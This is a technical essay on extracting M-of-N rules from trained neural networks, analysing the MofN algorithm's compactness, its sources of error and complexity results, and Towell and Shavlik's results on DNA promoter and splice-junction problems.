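Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh, in *Generalizing conjunctive and disjunctive rule learning to learning m-of-n concepts*, use this recurrence in a program that learns rules. The program stores each intermediate result to avoid recomputing it. This reuse is essential because the recurrence, written out as one nested formula without names for the intermediate results, repeats its own parts and produces C(N + 1, M) − 1 conditions. For "2 of 4" that is 9 conditions instead of 12, but for "10 of 20" it is still 352,715.

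Intermediate terms were not new to Towell and Shavlik. The domain theories they gave to KBANN already had them, as the labels of hidden units, and SUBSET created a new term for each set of positive links to stand for "some set of negative links cancels the surplus". Compared with rules that use such terms, the advantage of the M-of-N form for "10 of 20" is 210 to one, which is still large but far less than 184,756 to one. The intermediate terms are also hard for a human reader to interpret. T(11, 4) means that at least four of the first eleven antecedents are true, which corresponds to nothing in biology and changes if the antecedents are listed in a different order. A reader would have to work out that the 210 rules together only count true antecedents.

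### How hard it is to find interchangeable inputs

MofN's rules for a single unit are not always the shortest possible M-of-N rules. Maire (1997), in *A partial order for the M-of-N rule-extraction algorithm*, presented a way to unify them. Each combination of inputs can be written as a string of zeros and ones, and one string ranks below another if switching more inputs on turns the first into the second. MofN's rules for a unit correspond to the lowest-ranking strings that switch the unit on, which are the minimal sufficient sets of the proof above. Maire defined a different ranking, proved that its lowest strings also correspond to M-of-N rules equivalent to the unit, and found that it generates fewer rules.

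The unit with weights of 5.1 and 3.5 shows that there is room for such a saving. Any three of its seven antecedents supply at least 10.5, which exceeds the bias, so two rules can do the work of Towell and Shavlik's three:

- A if 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- A if 3 of {B, C, D, E, X, Y, Z}

The second rule covers both the mixed combinations and X, Y and Z together. It also covers some cases that the first rule already handles, which is harmless. MofN would not find this version because it counts within each cluster separately.

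MofN assumes that some inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their values never changes the unit's state. Maire also proved that deciding whether two inputs are interchangeable is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A small example shows why it is hard to tell whether swapping two inputs changes a unit's output. Suppose a unit has a bias of t + 1.5, a link of weight 2 from X, a link of weight 1 from Y, and further links with positive whole-number weights. Swapping X and Y changes the output only if some subset of the further weights adds up to exactly t. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

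Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether the unit treats the two inputs differently. A single selection of links that adds up to t proves that it does, and anyone can check the sum quickly, as NP requires. No comparably short proof is known that two inputs are always interchangeable, so that question is usually called coNP-complete. The distinction doesn't matter in practice, because a fast method for one question would also answer the other.

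MofN avoids the problem by treating links as interchangeable when their weights are close, but close weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for interchangeability. With a bias of 4, inputs with weights of 5 and 9 are interchangeable because either alone exceeds the bias. Inputs with weights of 6.2 and 6.0 are not interchangeable if the bias is 10.1 and the other links can supply exactly 4, because only the first input brings the total above the bias. Averaging the two weights to 6.1 then changes what the unit does, because the total with either input is 10.1, which does not exceed the bias.

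The hardness result is also less of an obstacle for an ordinary unit, because subset-sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. For 200 links with weights below 10, rounded to two decimal places, a program can keep a table of every total the links can reach, at most about 200,000 of them, and update it once per link. This takes around 40 million simple steps, which a modern computer can easily handle, but it would answer the question only for the rounded weights.

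### The same saving without a network

The binomial count applies to any set of conjunctions, including those in a decision tree, where each path from the root to a "yes" leaf is a conjunction. A tree that tests one antecedent at a time needs at least 126 "yes" leaves to represent "5 of 9", and the same argument applied to the false antecedents gives another 126 "no" leaves. A tree that can test "5 of 9" directly needs two leaves. Murphy and Pazzani's ID2-of-3 builds trees with such tests, and Beck and colleagues report that in some domains its trees were smaller and more accurate than standard ones.

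Towell and Shavlik rejected the idea that a more expressive language explains why MofN's rules did better than those of programs that revise rules directly. They noted that conjunctive rules can express anything that MofN's rules can, though "at a great increase in the number of rules". The increase may still matter for a program that learns from examples, because it has to learn each conjunction separately.

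Beck and colleagues show this with an artificial problem, recognising hands that contain a pair. Each hand had four cards from a small pack with six ranks and two suits. Two of the four cards can form a pair of a given rank in six ways, and the training data left out one of the six for each rank. A learner of conjunctions could find only the five ways it had seen. Their M-of-N learner, a modified version of a program called LORD, found the rule "at least 2 of the 4 cards have this rank" for every rank, so it also recognised the missing pairs.

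On real data, however, the M-of-N version of LORD was less accurate than the ordinary conjunctive version on 24 of 29 datasets, tied on 3 and more accurate on 2, with an average difference of 3 percentage points. A greedy search may not find the right rule even when M-of-N notation makes that rule short. The result is also evidence against the idea that most classification problems have an M-of-N structure, although a weak search could produce the same scores even if they did.

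Ghosh and colleagues used a more thorough search. Their relaxed-CNF rules are two-level checklists. Each checklist is satisfied when enough of its conditions are true, and the rule is satisfied when enough of its checklists are. Their program, CRR, learns the conditions and thresholds from data by integer linear programming, a method for finding the best whole-number solution to a set of constraints. They compared it on ten datasets with IMLI, a program that learns ordinary clauses. The table gives medians over five-fold cross-validation, which tests the rules on a different fifth of the data in each round.

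| Dataset | Conditions, ordinary clauses | Conditions, relaxed-CNF | Accuracy, ordinary clauses (%) | Accuracy, relaxed-CNF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 13 | 4.5 | 72.13 | 77.69 |
| Ionosphere | 8.5 | 20 | 89.29 | 91.43 |
| WDBC (breast cancer) | 7 | 34.5 | 93.91 | 94.69 |
| Magic | 24 | 31 | 71.97 | 81.31 |
| Tom's HW | 30 | 4 | 95.88 | 97.34 |
| Credit | 10 | 32 | 81.42 | 82.04 |
| Adult | 23 | 18 | 82.08 | 84.86 |
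| Twitter | 57 | 12 | 94.24 | 95.16 |
| Weather-AUS | 7 | 2 | 82.83 | 83.34 |
| Skin | 201 | 29 | 98.92 | 95.08 |

The relaxed rules were smaller on six datasets and larger on four, and more accurate on all but one. This is weaker evidence for compactness than the binomial count, because the count compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, while the two programs learned different rules from the same data. The M-of-N form cannot explain some of the differences in size. The relaxed rule for Australian weather has a median of two conditions, and an M-of-N rule with two conditions can only be a plain "and" or "or", which ordinary clauses express just as briefly. On the skin data, the relaxed rule was about a seventh of the size but nearly four percentage points less accurate.

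## Mathematical evidence on how far a rule can depart from its unit

The counts in the previous section compare different ways of writing the same behaviour. But MofN's rules sometimes behave differently from their units, because the algorithm alters each unit before writing its rule. Arithmetic can show which inputs might get a different answer and how many answers can change.

### Four sources of error

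Whether a unit is on depends on its margin, which is its net input minus its bias. The unit is on when the margin is positive. Write wᵢ for the weight of link i, aᵢ for the activation it carries and θ for the bias. MofN replaces aᵢ with a rounded value rᵢ, which is 0 or 1, replaces wᵢ with its cluster's average cᵢ, deletes some clusters, and moves the bias to θ′:

original margin = sum over all links (wᵢ × aᵢ) − θ

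simplified margin = sum over kept links (cᵢ × rᵢ) − θ′

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a difference with exactly four parts.

| Source of error | Its part of the difference |
|---|---|
| Rounding activations | sum over all links of wᵢ × (aᵢ − rᵢ) |
| Averaging weights | sum over all links of (wᵢ − cᵢ) × rᵢ |
| Dropping clusters | sum over dropped links of cᵢ × rᵢ |
| Moving the bias | θ′ − θ |

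The rule can give a different answer from the unit only if this difference is at least as large as the original margin, ignoring signs. If a unit is on with a margin of 3, the four changes together must reduce the margin by at least 3 for the rule to give "off". A large difference does not guarantee an error, because it may push the total further from the bias, and the parts may cancel. Retraining the bias helps because it can cancel some of what dropping took away.

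Towell and Shavlik define an error of omission as the rule failing to fire when the unit is on, and an error of commission as the rule firing when the unit is off. Rounding causes neither error at units that receive signals only from inputs, because the inputs in their problems are always exactly 0 or 1. It can cause errors at units that receive signals from hidden units.

For example, suppose five hidden units feed a conjunction that KBANN built, with weights of 4 and a bias of 18. If each hidden unit's net input exceeds its own bias by 2, each has an activation of 0.88, and all five antecedents count as true in the rule. Activations of 1 would supply a total of 20, but these supply only 17.6, so the rule fires while the unit is off. With four such antecedents and a bias of 14, the total would be 14.1, just enough to keep the unit on.

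When MofN retrains the biases, it raises the slope of the activation function to 5, which brings those activations to 0.99995 and switches the unit on. The rule then agrees with the altered network but still disagrees with the originally trained one, in which the unit was off.

### What averaging can change

A weight's deviation is the weight minus its cluster's average, so the deviations in a cluster add up to zero. Averaging the weights subtracts the sum of the active links' deviations from the net input, so it changes nothing when the cluster's links are all off or all on.

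Averaging the weights in a cluster changes the net input most when the active links are exactly those with weights above the average, or exactly those with weights below it. The total excess of the weights above the average equals the total shortfall of those below it, so each is half of the cluster's total absolute deviation. Averaging therefore shifts the net input by at most half of that deviation. For a unit with several clusters, the limit is the sum of the clusters' limits.

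One example is the unit whose rule Towell and colleagues left as a weighted sum in 1991. It has a bias of 10, three strong links with weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and four weaker links with weights of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. The calculation is an illustration based on their figure, not a result they reported. The strong links average 6.07 and the weaker links average 3.3. The figure gives 3.2 for the weaker links, which leads to the same rule.

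The limits are 0.13 for the strong cluster and 0.2 for the weaker one, or 0.33 together. Only five of the 128 combinations of inputs have a margin that small, so the bound alone guarantees that the answers for the other 123 stay the same. The table covers the counts of active links that bring the total closest to the bias.

| Strong links active | Weaker links active | Original net input | After averaging | State of the unit |
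|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9.7 to 10.1 | 9.9 | on for one combination of the four, then off for all |
| 0 | 4 | 13.2 | 13.2 | on in both cases |
| 1 | 1 | 9.1 to 9.7 | 9.4 | off in both cases |
| 1 | 2 | 12.4 to 13.0 | 12.7 | on in both cases |
| 2 | 0 | 12.0 to 12.2 | 12.1 | on in both cases |

The links with weights of 3.5, 3.3 and 3.3 add up to 10.1 and switch the original unit on. After averaging, they add up to 9.9 and the unit stays off. This is the only one of the 128 combinations for which averaging changes the answer.

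Changing the bias cannot fix the error. After averaging, each of the four sets of three weaker links totals 9.9, but the original unit was on for only one of them. A bias below 9.9 would correct that one but wrongly switch the unit on for the other three.

The averaged unit needs the three rules given earlier, the last of which requires all four weaker links. Replacing that last rule with the lost combination, a conjunction of the three weaker links that add up to 10.1, would describe the original unit exactly with the same number of rules and one condition fewer. MofN cannot produce the replacement rule because averaging removes the difference between the link with weight 3.1 and the others.

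Accepting more errors allows a much shorter description. The single rule "at least 3 of the 7" agrees with the original unit on 122 of the 128 combinations. It wrongly stays off for the three pairs of strong links and wrongly fires for three of the sets of weaker links. MofN would produce this rule if the user raised the distance for merging clusters from 0.25 to 3, because all seven links would then share an average weight of 4.5. The limit on the averaging error would be 4.7. Although 47 of the 128 combinations have a margin smaller than that, only six answers would change, so the limit is a worst-case guarantee that poorly predicts the actual number of errors.

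Averaging can cause a large error even with the usual distance limit of 0.25. Suppose ten links have weights of 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and so on up to 4.8. If the algorithm measures the distance between clusters by their nearest members, all ten links join one cluster, and averaging can shift the net input by 2.5. If it uses the clusters' averages, the links form several clusters. Towell and Shavlik do not say which they used. The 1991 unit suggests nearest members, because with averages and a limit of 0.25, either the 3.5 or the 3.1 would have stayed outside the weaker cluster. However, Towell and colleagues did not give their limit that year.

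### What dropping can lose

Dropping a cluster usually changes the net input by more than averaging does. A cluster of k links with weight c contributes between 0 and k × c to the net input, and nothing once it is dropped. The exact elimination test ensures that this change is harmless, but the heuristic test does not ensure this for input combinations missing from the training examples.

A second constructed example isolates the effect by using the earlier variant of unit Z with a bias of 10.4, but setting the three strong links to exactly 6.1 and the four weak ones to 1.1, so that averaging and rounding cause no error. The weak cluster changes the unit's output for only three input combinations, those with one strong link and all four weak ones active.

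If no training example contains any of the three combinations, the heuristic test deletes the weak cluster. The remaining rule, "at least 2 of 3", is wrong for those three of the 128 combinations. Moving the bias can correct them only by adding many more errors. A bias below 6.1 would give "at least 1 of 3", which fires for all 48 combinations with exactly one strong link active and is wrong for 45 of them.

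Accepting the error does shorten the description here. The exact version needs a second rule, which requires one strong link and all four weak ones, and a reader might well prefer to leave it out. How much this matters depends on how often the three combinations it covers occur. They make up 2.3% of cases if all 128 combinations are equally likely, but the share could be zero if the weak conditions exclude one another, or far higher if they tend to occur together.

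Adjusting the bias helps more when a dropped cluster has many small links. Suppose MofN drops 100 links, each with a weight of 0.1. Together they could add anything from 0 to 10, so lowering the bias by 5 reduces the largest possible error from 10 to 5. If each link is independently active half the time, the usual error is much smaller, because the cluster's contribution averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

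Independence is a strong assumption for DNA. Each position has four input units, exactly one of which is active, so a unit connected to all 228 inputs of the promoter network (one of Towell and Shavlik's two DNA problems) receives only 57 active signals. This lowers the worst case. But neighbouring positions can favour the same letters, as in the stretches rich in C and T that help mark the end of an intron, and then many small contributions add up in the same direction. A single new bias can correct the average of these contributions but not their variation between sequences.

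### Which answers the retrained biases aim for

The bias that best imitates the original unit may not give the most correct answers. Towell and Shavlik do not specify the target values for retraining the biases, but the targets are presumably the correct answers for the training examples. If so, retraining favours accuracy over fidelity.

As an extreme example, suppose a network has a single unit, which has five equal links and switches on when at least three are active, while the correct rule is "at least 2 of 5". The network is wrong for 10 of the 32 input combinations, those with exactly two active links. Retraining on the correct answers lowers the bias and produces the correct rule, with 100% accuracy and 69% fidelity. If the network's own answers are used instead, the bias stays where it was, and the rule has 100% fidelity and 69% accuracy.

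The two targets mostly agree on the training examples, because the original training continued until the network classified nearly all of them correctly or stopped improving. They differ on the examples that the network still gets wrong. Correct answers exist only for examples that somebody has classified, but anyone can run the network on new inputs and record its answers. Retraining on those answers could include combinations missing from the training set, such as one strong link with all four weak ones in the previous example.

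The training examples give correct answers only for the output units, so backpropagation adjusts a hidden unit's bias in whatever way reduces the error at the outputs. The biases of two hidden units can therefore change in ways that compensate for each other, so that the final answers stay correct but the rules named after those units no longer describe when the units switch on.

One remedy would be to record the state of every hidden unit in the original network and choose each new bias to reproduce those states as often as possible. This would not need backpropagation, because a unit has a limited number of possible totals after clustering, and a program could try one bias between each neighbouring pair and count the disagreements with the recorded states. Towell and Shavlik describe no such step. It would help only where changing the bias can improve fidelity, which it cannot do in either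 of the constructed examples above.

### How closely simple weights can match any unit

Those examples involve a few small units, but Servedio showed in *Every Linear Threshold Function Has a Low-Weight Approximator* that every threshold unit has a close approximation whose weights are whole numbers of limited size.

Some units with n inputs need whole-number weights of about 2^(n log n) to be copied exactly, and most need weights that grow exponentially with n. Servedio proved that if the copy may disagree with the original on a share ε of all input patterns, whole-number weights no larger than √n × 2^Õ(1/ε²) are enough, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. For any fixed ε, this bound grows only with the square root of n.

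The proof compares error with margin, as the decomposition above does. If many of the weights are of similar size, Servedio rounds each one to the nearest multiple of a small step. The sign of the margin can change only if the combined rounding error is large or the original margin is small. Both are rare for random inputs, because individual rounding errors tend to cancel and a sum of many sizeable weights rarely falls close to any particular value. If the weights decrease quickly in size, the largest few almost always determine the answer, and Servedio discards the rest. These two operations resemble MofN's averaging and dropping.

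Servedio uses a unit that compares two binary numbers of n digits each to illustrate how much smaller the weights of an approximation can be. An exact version needs weights that grow exponentially with n, since every digit can matter when all the earlier digits agree. But two random numbers agree in their first seven digits only once in 128 times, so a unit that uses only those digits is right more than 99% of the time, however long the numbers are.

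The theorem gives M-of-N rules much less support than it might appear to, because the size of a unit's weights does not determine the length of its rules. The approximate unit for comparing numbers has few weights, but they are 64, 32, 16 and so on, which form no clusters of interchangeable conditions, so the unit has no short counting rule. To prove that weights proportional to √n are sometimes unavoidable, Servedio used a unit that is on when one special input is on and at least half of the other n are on. That unit needs a large weight, but a single short rule describes it exactly.

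The guarantee is also too weak for units of the size that Towell and Shavlik studied. The rounding argument requires the squares of the weights, scaled so that the largest weight is 1, to add up to at least 144/ε². For an error of 5%, a unit therefore needs at least 57,600 links. For any smaller unit, the proof uses the old result about exact copies and gives no saving. Servedio studied how the weights grow with n and did not try to find the best constants, so smaller units may well have good approximations that the proof does not cover. The theorem also measures error over inputs drawn uniformly at random, and DNA sequences are not distributed that way.

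### Finding the best rule and checking a given one

If a single M-of-N rule describes a unit exactly, a program can find it quickly. Make all the weights positive by negating conditions where necessary, and sort the links from heaviest to lightest. The antecedents in the rule must be the N heaviest links for some N, because a link left out of the rule cannot be as heavy as one that the rule includes. The unit then computes "at least M of the N heaviest" when two sums fall on the right sides of the bias:

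- the M lightest of those N links exceed the bias by themselves
- the M − 1 heaviest, together with every link outside the N, do not exceed it

This extends the test by Liu and colleagues described earlier and also works when the unit has irrelevant links. A unit with 20 links has only 210 pairs of M and N to try.

The difficult case is a unit that no single rule describes exactly, where the task is to find the rule that disagrees with the unit on the fewest inputs. A technical report, *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996), is associated with the claim that finding this best M-of-N rule is computationally hard even for one unit. The claim concerns the worst case as the number of links grows. A unit with seven links has 10,206 M-of-N expressions, including those with negated conditions, and a computer can compare all of them with the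 unit on all 128 inputs almost instantly. With 20 links there are about 46 billion expressions and a million inputs, which makes comparing them all impractical. MofN does not search for the best rule. A hardness result would justify using a heuristic, but it would not show how close MofN comes to the best rule.

Checking the rules MofN produces for one unit is much easier. For each combination of counts, a program can add up the lightest links that fit it, and then the heaviest, to get the range of original net inputs shown in the earlier table. If the whole range lies on one side of the bias, every input with those counts has the same answer. The 1991 unit has 20 combinations of counts, and only one, three weaker links and no strong ones, has a range that includes the bias. This check would show exactly where a rule may fail, and it would take little computation as long as there are few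 clusters.

The same ranges could prevent all errors of commission. If the algorithm wrote a rule only when the lightest links that fit it exceeded the original bias, the rule could never fire while the unit was off. Logicians call such rules sound, and they call a set of rules complete if it also covers every case in which the conclusion holds. MofN's rules for the 1991 unit happen to be sound but incomplete, because they never fire wrongly but miss one combination. The shorter rule "at least 3 of the 7" is neither sound nor complete.

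*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) builds an extraction method around this idea. The method arranges the possible inputs in a partial order so that it can skip parts of the search, and the paper proves it sound and complete for a class of networks it calls regular. Other networks always contain regular subnetworks, so the method extracts rules from each of these and combines them in a way that preserves soundness. For networks in general, the extracted rules are therefore correct but may not cover everything the network does. The paper also reports very high fidelity in experiments. MofN has no comparable guarantee, because both averaging and a moved bias can make a rule fire wrongly.

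The error rates of the individual rules also limit the error rate of the whole set. Suppose each rule disagrees with its unit on a small share of cases when the other units have the states they have in the original network. If every rule matches its unit on a particular input, applying the rules in order from the inputs upwards gives every unit, including the output, its original state. The whole set is therefore wrong on at most the sum of the individual shares. Ten rules that each fail on 1% of cases give a fidelity of at least 90%. The true figure may be higher, because several rules may fail on the same cases and a wrong hidden unit may not affect the output.

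Deciding whether a rule about the whole network is true for every input is much harder. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that this problem is coNP-complete for M-of-N rules, like the earlier question of whether two inputs are always interchangeable. One input that breaks the rule refutes it, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such input exists. The result covers networks of ReLU units, which output their net input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and Boolean networks, whose units are either on or off.

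The two proofs have different implications for MofN. In the ReLU case, the difficulty comes from the network, which Wurm builds to evaluate a logical formula, so that a simple rule about its output is true only if nothing can satisfy the formula. In the Boolean case, Wurm allows each condition in an M-of-N rule to be a complicated formula, and it is hard to decide whether that condition can ever hold. The antecedents in MofN are single inputs or named units, so the Boolean proof does not establish how hard MofN's rules are to check. Neither proof conflicts with the quick check for one unit. The hard part is to find out whether the earlier units can ever produce a combination that breaks a hidden unit's rule.

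Wurm also found that a finite, consistent set of M-of-N rules can fix the continuous output of a ReLU network for every input only if that output is constant. Otherwise, someone could alter the network slightly inside a small region and it would still satisfy every rule. MofN avoids this limit by considering only whether a unit is on or off, which leaves finitely many cases when the inputs are also binary. As a result, its rules do not record how far a unit was from switching.

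A user who cannot prove that rules match a network can still estimate how often they do. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,500 randomly chosen inputs are enough to measure fidelity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the network is. The inputs don't need to be labeled with correct answers, because fidelity compares the rules only with the network. Wurm avoids the word "fidelity" because authors frequently use it for a weaker property, agreement with the training data, which can be high even when the rules and the network differ on other inputs.

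## Tests on two DNA problems

Towell and Shavlik measured the accuracy and fidelity of MofN's rules on two problems from molecular biology. They chose these problems because each came with classified examples and an approximately correct domain theory, and few real-world problems had both. In each problem, a program has to classify a stretch of DNA from its sequence of nucleotides, the chemical units abbreviated A, C, G and T.

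### Promoters and splice junctions

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds and starts the expression of a gene. The promoter dataset has 53 promoters from a compilation that Hawley and McClure published in 1983, and 53 sequences that Towell and Shavlik cut at random from a piece of viral DNA. That DNA does not bind RNA polymerase, so it presumably contains no promoters. Each sequence has 57 positions, 50 before the point where the cell starts to copy the gene and seven after it. The network has four inputs for each position, or 228 in total.

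The domain theory for promoters has 14 rules. Under these rules, a promoter needs a "contact" region, where the protein can bind, and a suitable "conformation", or twist of the DNA helix. Contact requires two binding sites, called minus 35 and minus 10 after their approximate positions. Four alternative rules describe each site, and four more describe the conformation.

These rules come from consensus sequences, which list the most common letter at each position. But no letter is present in every promoter, and even the most frequent letters at the minus 10 site occur in only about 85% of promoters. If all six letters of a site were that common and independent, only 38% of promoters would have all six. The theory requires a complete match at several sites, so it is far too strict. It rejects all 106 sequences, including the 53 that are promoters.

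The other problem is to find splice junctions. In higher organisms, genes contain stretches called introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes a protein, and exons, which it keeps. A program has to decide whether the centre of a 60-letter sequence is a boundary from exon to intron, a boundary from intron to exon, or neither. The dataset that Noordewier and colleagues introduced has 3,190 sequences. About a quarter have each type of boundary, and half have none. Towell and Shavlik used a random 1,000 of them because computing resources were limited.

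The 21 starting rules for splice junctions come from biology textbooks and classify 61% of the examples correctly. They identify 40% of the intron-to-exon boundaries but only 3% of the exon-to-intron ones. These figures imply that the rules classify almost all of the remaining sequences correctly, because they label nearly every sequence "neither".

### The competing methods

MofN's main rival was SUBSET, which extracted its rules from the same kind of network. Towell and Shavlik also compared MofN with three programs that do not use neural networks:

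- EITHER revises the domain theory directly until it fits the training examples.
- C4.5 ignores the domain theory, builds decision trees from the examples and turns them into rules.
- LINUS runs C4.5 with extra input features, which record whether each conclusion in the domain theory holds for an example.

The promoter results for EITHER came from the doctoral thesis of Dirk Ourston, one of its developers, rather than from a new run. There were no EITHER results for splice junctions because it cannot handle a domain theory that contains negation.

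Towell and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the examples and testing on the remaining tenth in each round. They ran the procedure ten times and averaged the results. In their 1991 tests, they ran it eleven times, trained on only eight tenths of the examples, and used another tenth to decide when to stop training, to guard against overfitting.

### Accuracy on new sequences

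On the promoter problem, MofN's rules made significantly fewer errors on test examples than the rules from any of the other four methods, with at least 99% confidence. The other four methods performed about equally. The difference between MofN's rules and the networks they came from was not significant.

MofN had no such lead on splice junctions. Its rules, the networks, C4.5 and LINUS were statistically indistinguishable, and only SUBSET was significantly worse. A program with no domain theory therefore did as well as building a network from rules, training it and extracting rules again, possibly because C4.5 had about 900 splice-junction examples to learn from and only about 95 promoter examples.

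Towell and Shavlik published the error rates as a bar chart without numerical values, but other work on the promoter data indicates roughly how large they were. Ortega's *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* put the accuracy of systems that combine a domain theory with training examples at around 93%. Mahoney (1996), in *Combining Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Methods to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule-Bases*, plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. EITHER, C4.5 and an ordinary backpropagation network stayed below 90% even with 90 examples, while KBANN passed 90% after more than 40. The KBANN results came from Towell and used different training sets, so the comparison is approximate.

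Mahoney also tested a larger promoter dataset of 468 sequences. His program, RAPTURE, which revises rules with numerical weights, remained significantly more accurate than C4.5 with as many as 400 training examples, and KBANN did about as well as RAPTURE by that point. The number of examples therefore cannot fully explain why C4.5 caught up on splice junctions.

Towell and Shavlik were somewhat surprised that LINUS did no better than plain C4.5 on promoters. A likely reason is that LINUS's extra features carried almost no information. The theory's conclusion "promoter" is false for all 106 sequences, and by Ortega's counts only four satisfy the contact rule.

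The significance tests warrant some caution because each promoter test set has only ten or eleven sequences, and repeating the cross-validation reshuffles the same 106 sequences. The repeated results are not independent, so tests that treat them as independent overstate how certain a difference is.

### Agreement with the network

Towell and Shavlik also reported the fidelity of the extracted rules, but only on training examples.

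| Problem and method | Overall agreement | Agreement when the network was right | Agreement when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

MofN's rules matched the network more closely than SUBSET's on both problems, but the 99% overall agreement for promoters does not fit the other figures in its row. Overall agreement is an average of the two rates beside it, weighted by how often the network was right, so it cannot be higher than both. Rounding could explain this only if the network made almost no mistakes on its training examples. The figures in the SUBSET row, which should describe the same networks, imply an error rate of about 5%. At that rate, MofN's 0.98 and 0.10 would give an overall agreement of about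 94%. Either one of the figures is a misprint or the columns come from different calculations, so the 99% is not a reliable measure of MofN's fidelity.

The splice-junction figures are consistent and imply that the network was right on about 97% of roughly 900 training examples. MofN's rules would then disagree with the network on about 44 examples that it got right and about 19 that it got wrong. Most of the disagreements were therefore errors that the rules introduced.

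The last column matters most to someone who wants to use the rules to explain the network's mistakes. Suppose a network wrongly classifies a sequence as a promoter, and a biologist checks the rules to find out why. Nine times out of ten, the rules would classify the sequence as a non-promoter, which wouldn't explain the network's answer. With only two possible answers, the rules are correct whenever their answer differs from the network's wrong one. On splice junctions, with three possible answers, the rules reproduced the network's mistake in 31% of cases and otherwise gave either the correct answer or a different wrong one.

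Rules that are wrong more often will share more of the network's errors by chance, so SUBSET's higher figures in this column don't make its rules a better guide to the network's mistakes. On promoters, SUBSET's rules were wrong on 10% of the examples that the network got right, compared with 2% for MofN's rules.

A network makes few mistakes on the examples it trained on, so the last column is based on few cases. At an error rate of 5%, each promoter network would have made about five mistakes. Networks would make more mistakes on new sequences, and those would be of more practical interest, but Towell and Shavlik gave no fidelity figures for test examples. The loss of small weights, described for single units in the previous section, could matter more on new sequences, because MofN's heuristic test keeps only the clusters that make a difference on training examples.

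### The size of the rule sets

SUBSET extracted an average of 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. These rule sets were too large to fit on Towell and Shavlik's chart comparing the methods. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the initial domain theories and about the same number of antecedents. MofN's individual rules were slightly longer than SUBSET's and contained more negated conditions.

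The comparison favors MofN because it counts rules before the algorithm's last step, which removes the weights. That step can split one rule into as many as five and repeat some antecedents. Towell and Shavlik admitted that their counts "blithely ignore these complications". A weighted-sum rule with three groups of antecedents therefore counts as one rule, just like a plain conjunction from SUBSET.

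Towell and Shavlik extracted the published promoter rules from a network trained on all 106 sequences. There are nine rules, compared with 14 in the domain theory, and all of the reduction came from deleting part of the theory. The four conformation rules are gone, and the rule for contact has merged with the rule for promoters. Each binding site still has four rules. M-of-N rules kept the total from growing, since each remaining unit needed only one rule.

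The deletion of the conformation rules may reflect the biology. EITHER also removed these rules, and LINUS rarely used them. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the positions outside the two binding sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. Ortega added that a domain expert supported removing the rules.

### Reading the promoter rules

The top rule says that a sequence is a promoter if it has both a minus 35 site and a minus 10 site. The other eight rules describe the sites. The easiest of them to read is this one for minus 35:

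minus 35 if at least 3 of {C at −37, T at −35, G at −34, A at −33, C at −32}

The corresponding rule in the domain theory required all five of these letters and a T at −36. If all letters were equally likely, one sequence in 4,096 would satisfy the original rule and about one in ten the new one. The new rule is still easy to understand, and it replaces ten conjunctions.

One of the rules for minus 10 is harder to follow:

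minus 10 if at least 2 of {C at −12, A at −11, T at −7} and none of {A or G at −12, C, G or T at −11, C or G at −7}

The second list allows only A at −11, C or T at −12, and A or T at −7. The first list then requires C at −12 or T at −7. Of the 64 ways to fill positions −12, −11 and −7, three satisfy the rule: C-A-T, C-A-A and T-A-T. The domain theory accepted only T-A-T. The M-of-N form is no shorter here, because the rule uses ten letters, while three conjunctions of three conditions would describe the same behaviour with nine.

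Five of the eight site rules kept their weights. One of them, also for minus 10, fires if its total score is over 10. The weights below come from the published rule, rearranged by position. Letters not listed score zero.

| Position | Letters that raise the score | Letters that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| −13 | T (3.8), G (3.0) | A (3.0) |
| −12 | A (3.8) | none |
| −10 | A (3.8), C (3.0) | T (3.0) |
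| −8 | T (3.8) | none |

Biologists call such a table a weight matrix, and Towell and Shavlik pointed out that their rules could take this form. The original rule accepted only T, A, A and T at the four positions, one of 256 possible combinations. The extracted rule accepted 26.

This rule would be easy to simplify if MofN took into account that a position can hold only one letter. Two M-of-N rules would be enough, both of which also require that −13 is not A and −10 is not T:

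- at least 3 of {T at −13, A at −12, A at −10, T at −8}
- at least 2 of those four, and G at −13 or C at −10

MofN's simplification step appears to treat the letters as if they could occur together. The same weights would then need seven rules, which is over the limit of five, so MofN keeps the weighted sum. Another of the five weighted rules has only two groups of antecedents and, with the printed weights, would reduce to two rules. MofN should have simplified it under the 1993 limit, so the published table may follow the stricter 1991 practice.

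The rules that Towell and Shavlik published in 1991 include one with the same three main weights as the minus 10 rule in the table, which suggests that both describe the same unit. The 1991 version has two more groups of small weights. One adds 1.0 to the score for T at −12 and for A at −8, and the other subtracts 1.0 for each of the remaining letters that score zero in the table. The 1991 version accepts 18 of the 256 combinations and the 1993 version accepts 26. Leaving out the two groups changes the answer for 12 combinations, because the 1993 version accepts ten that the 1991 version rejects and rejects two that the 1991 version accepts. The 1993 version is shorter but may match the network less closely.

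Towell and Shavlik described their rules as "somewhat murky", though much easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links.

### Why rules might beat their own network

In his thesis, Towell called it surprising that extracted rules were often more accurate than their network on new examples. A network can express every M-of-N rule and much else, so the rules cannot be more accurate because they are more expressive. Towell and Shavlik proposed that extraction reduces overfitting. An overfitted network has learned accidental features of its training examples, which help it on those examples but mislead it on new ones. If the network stores these features in many small weights, MofN will delete most of them.

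In early tests, the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both DNA problems. Towell and Shavlik then changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting. The networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant on either problem. This is the best evidence that extraction removes accidental features, since rules that had already lost them would have little to gain from better training.

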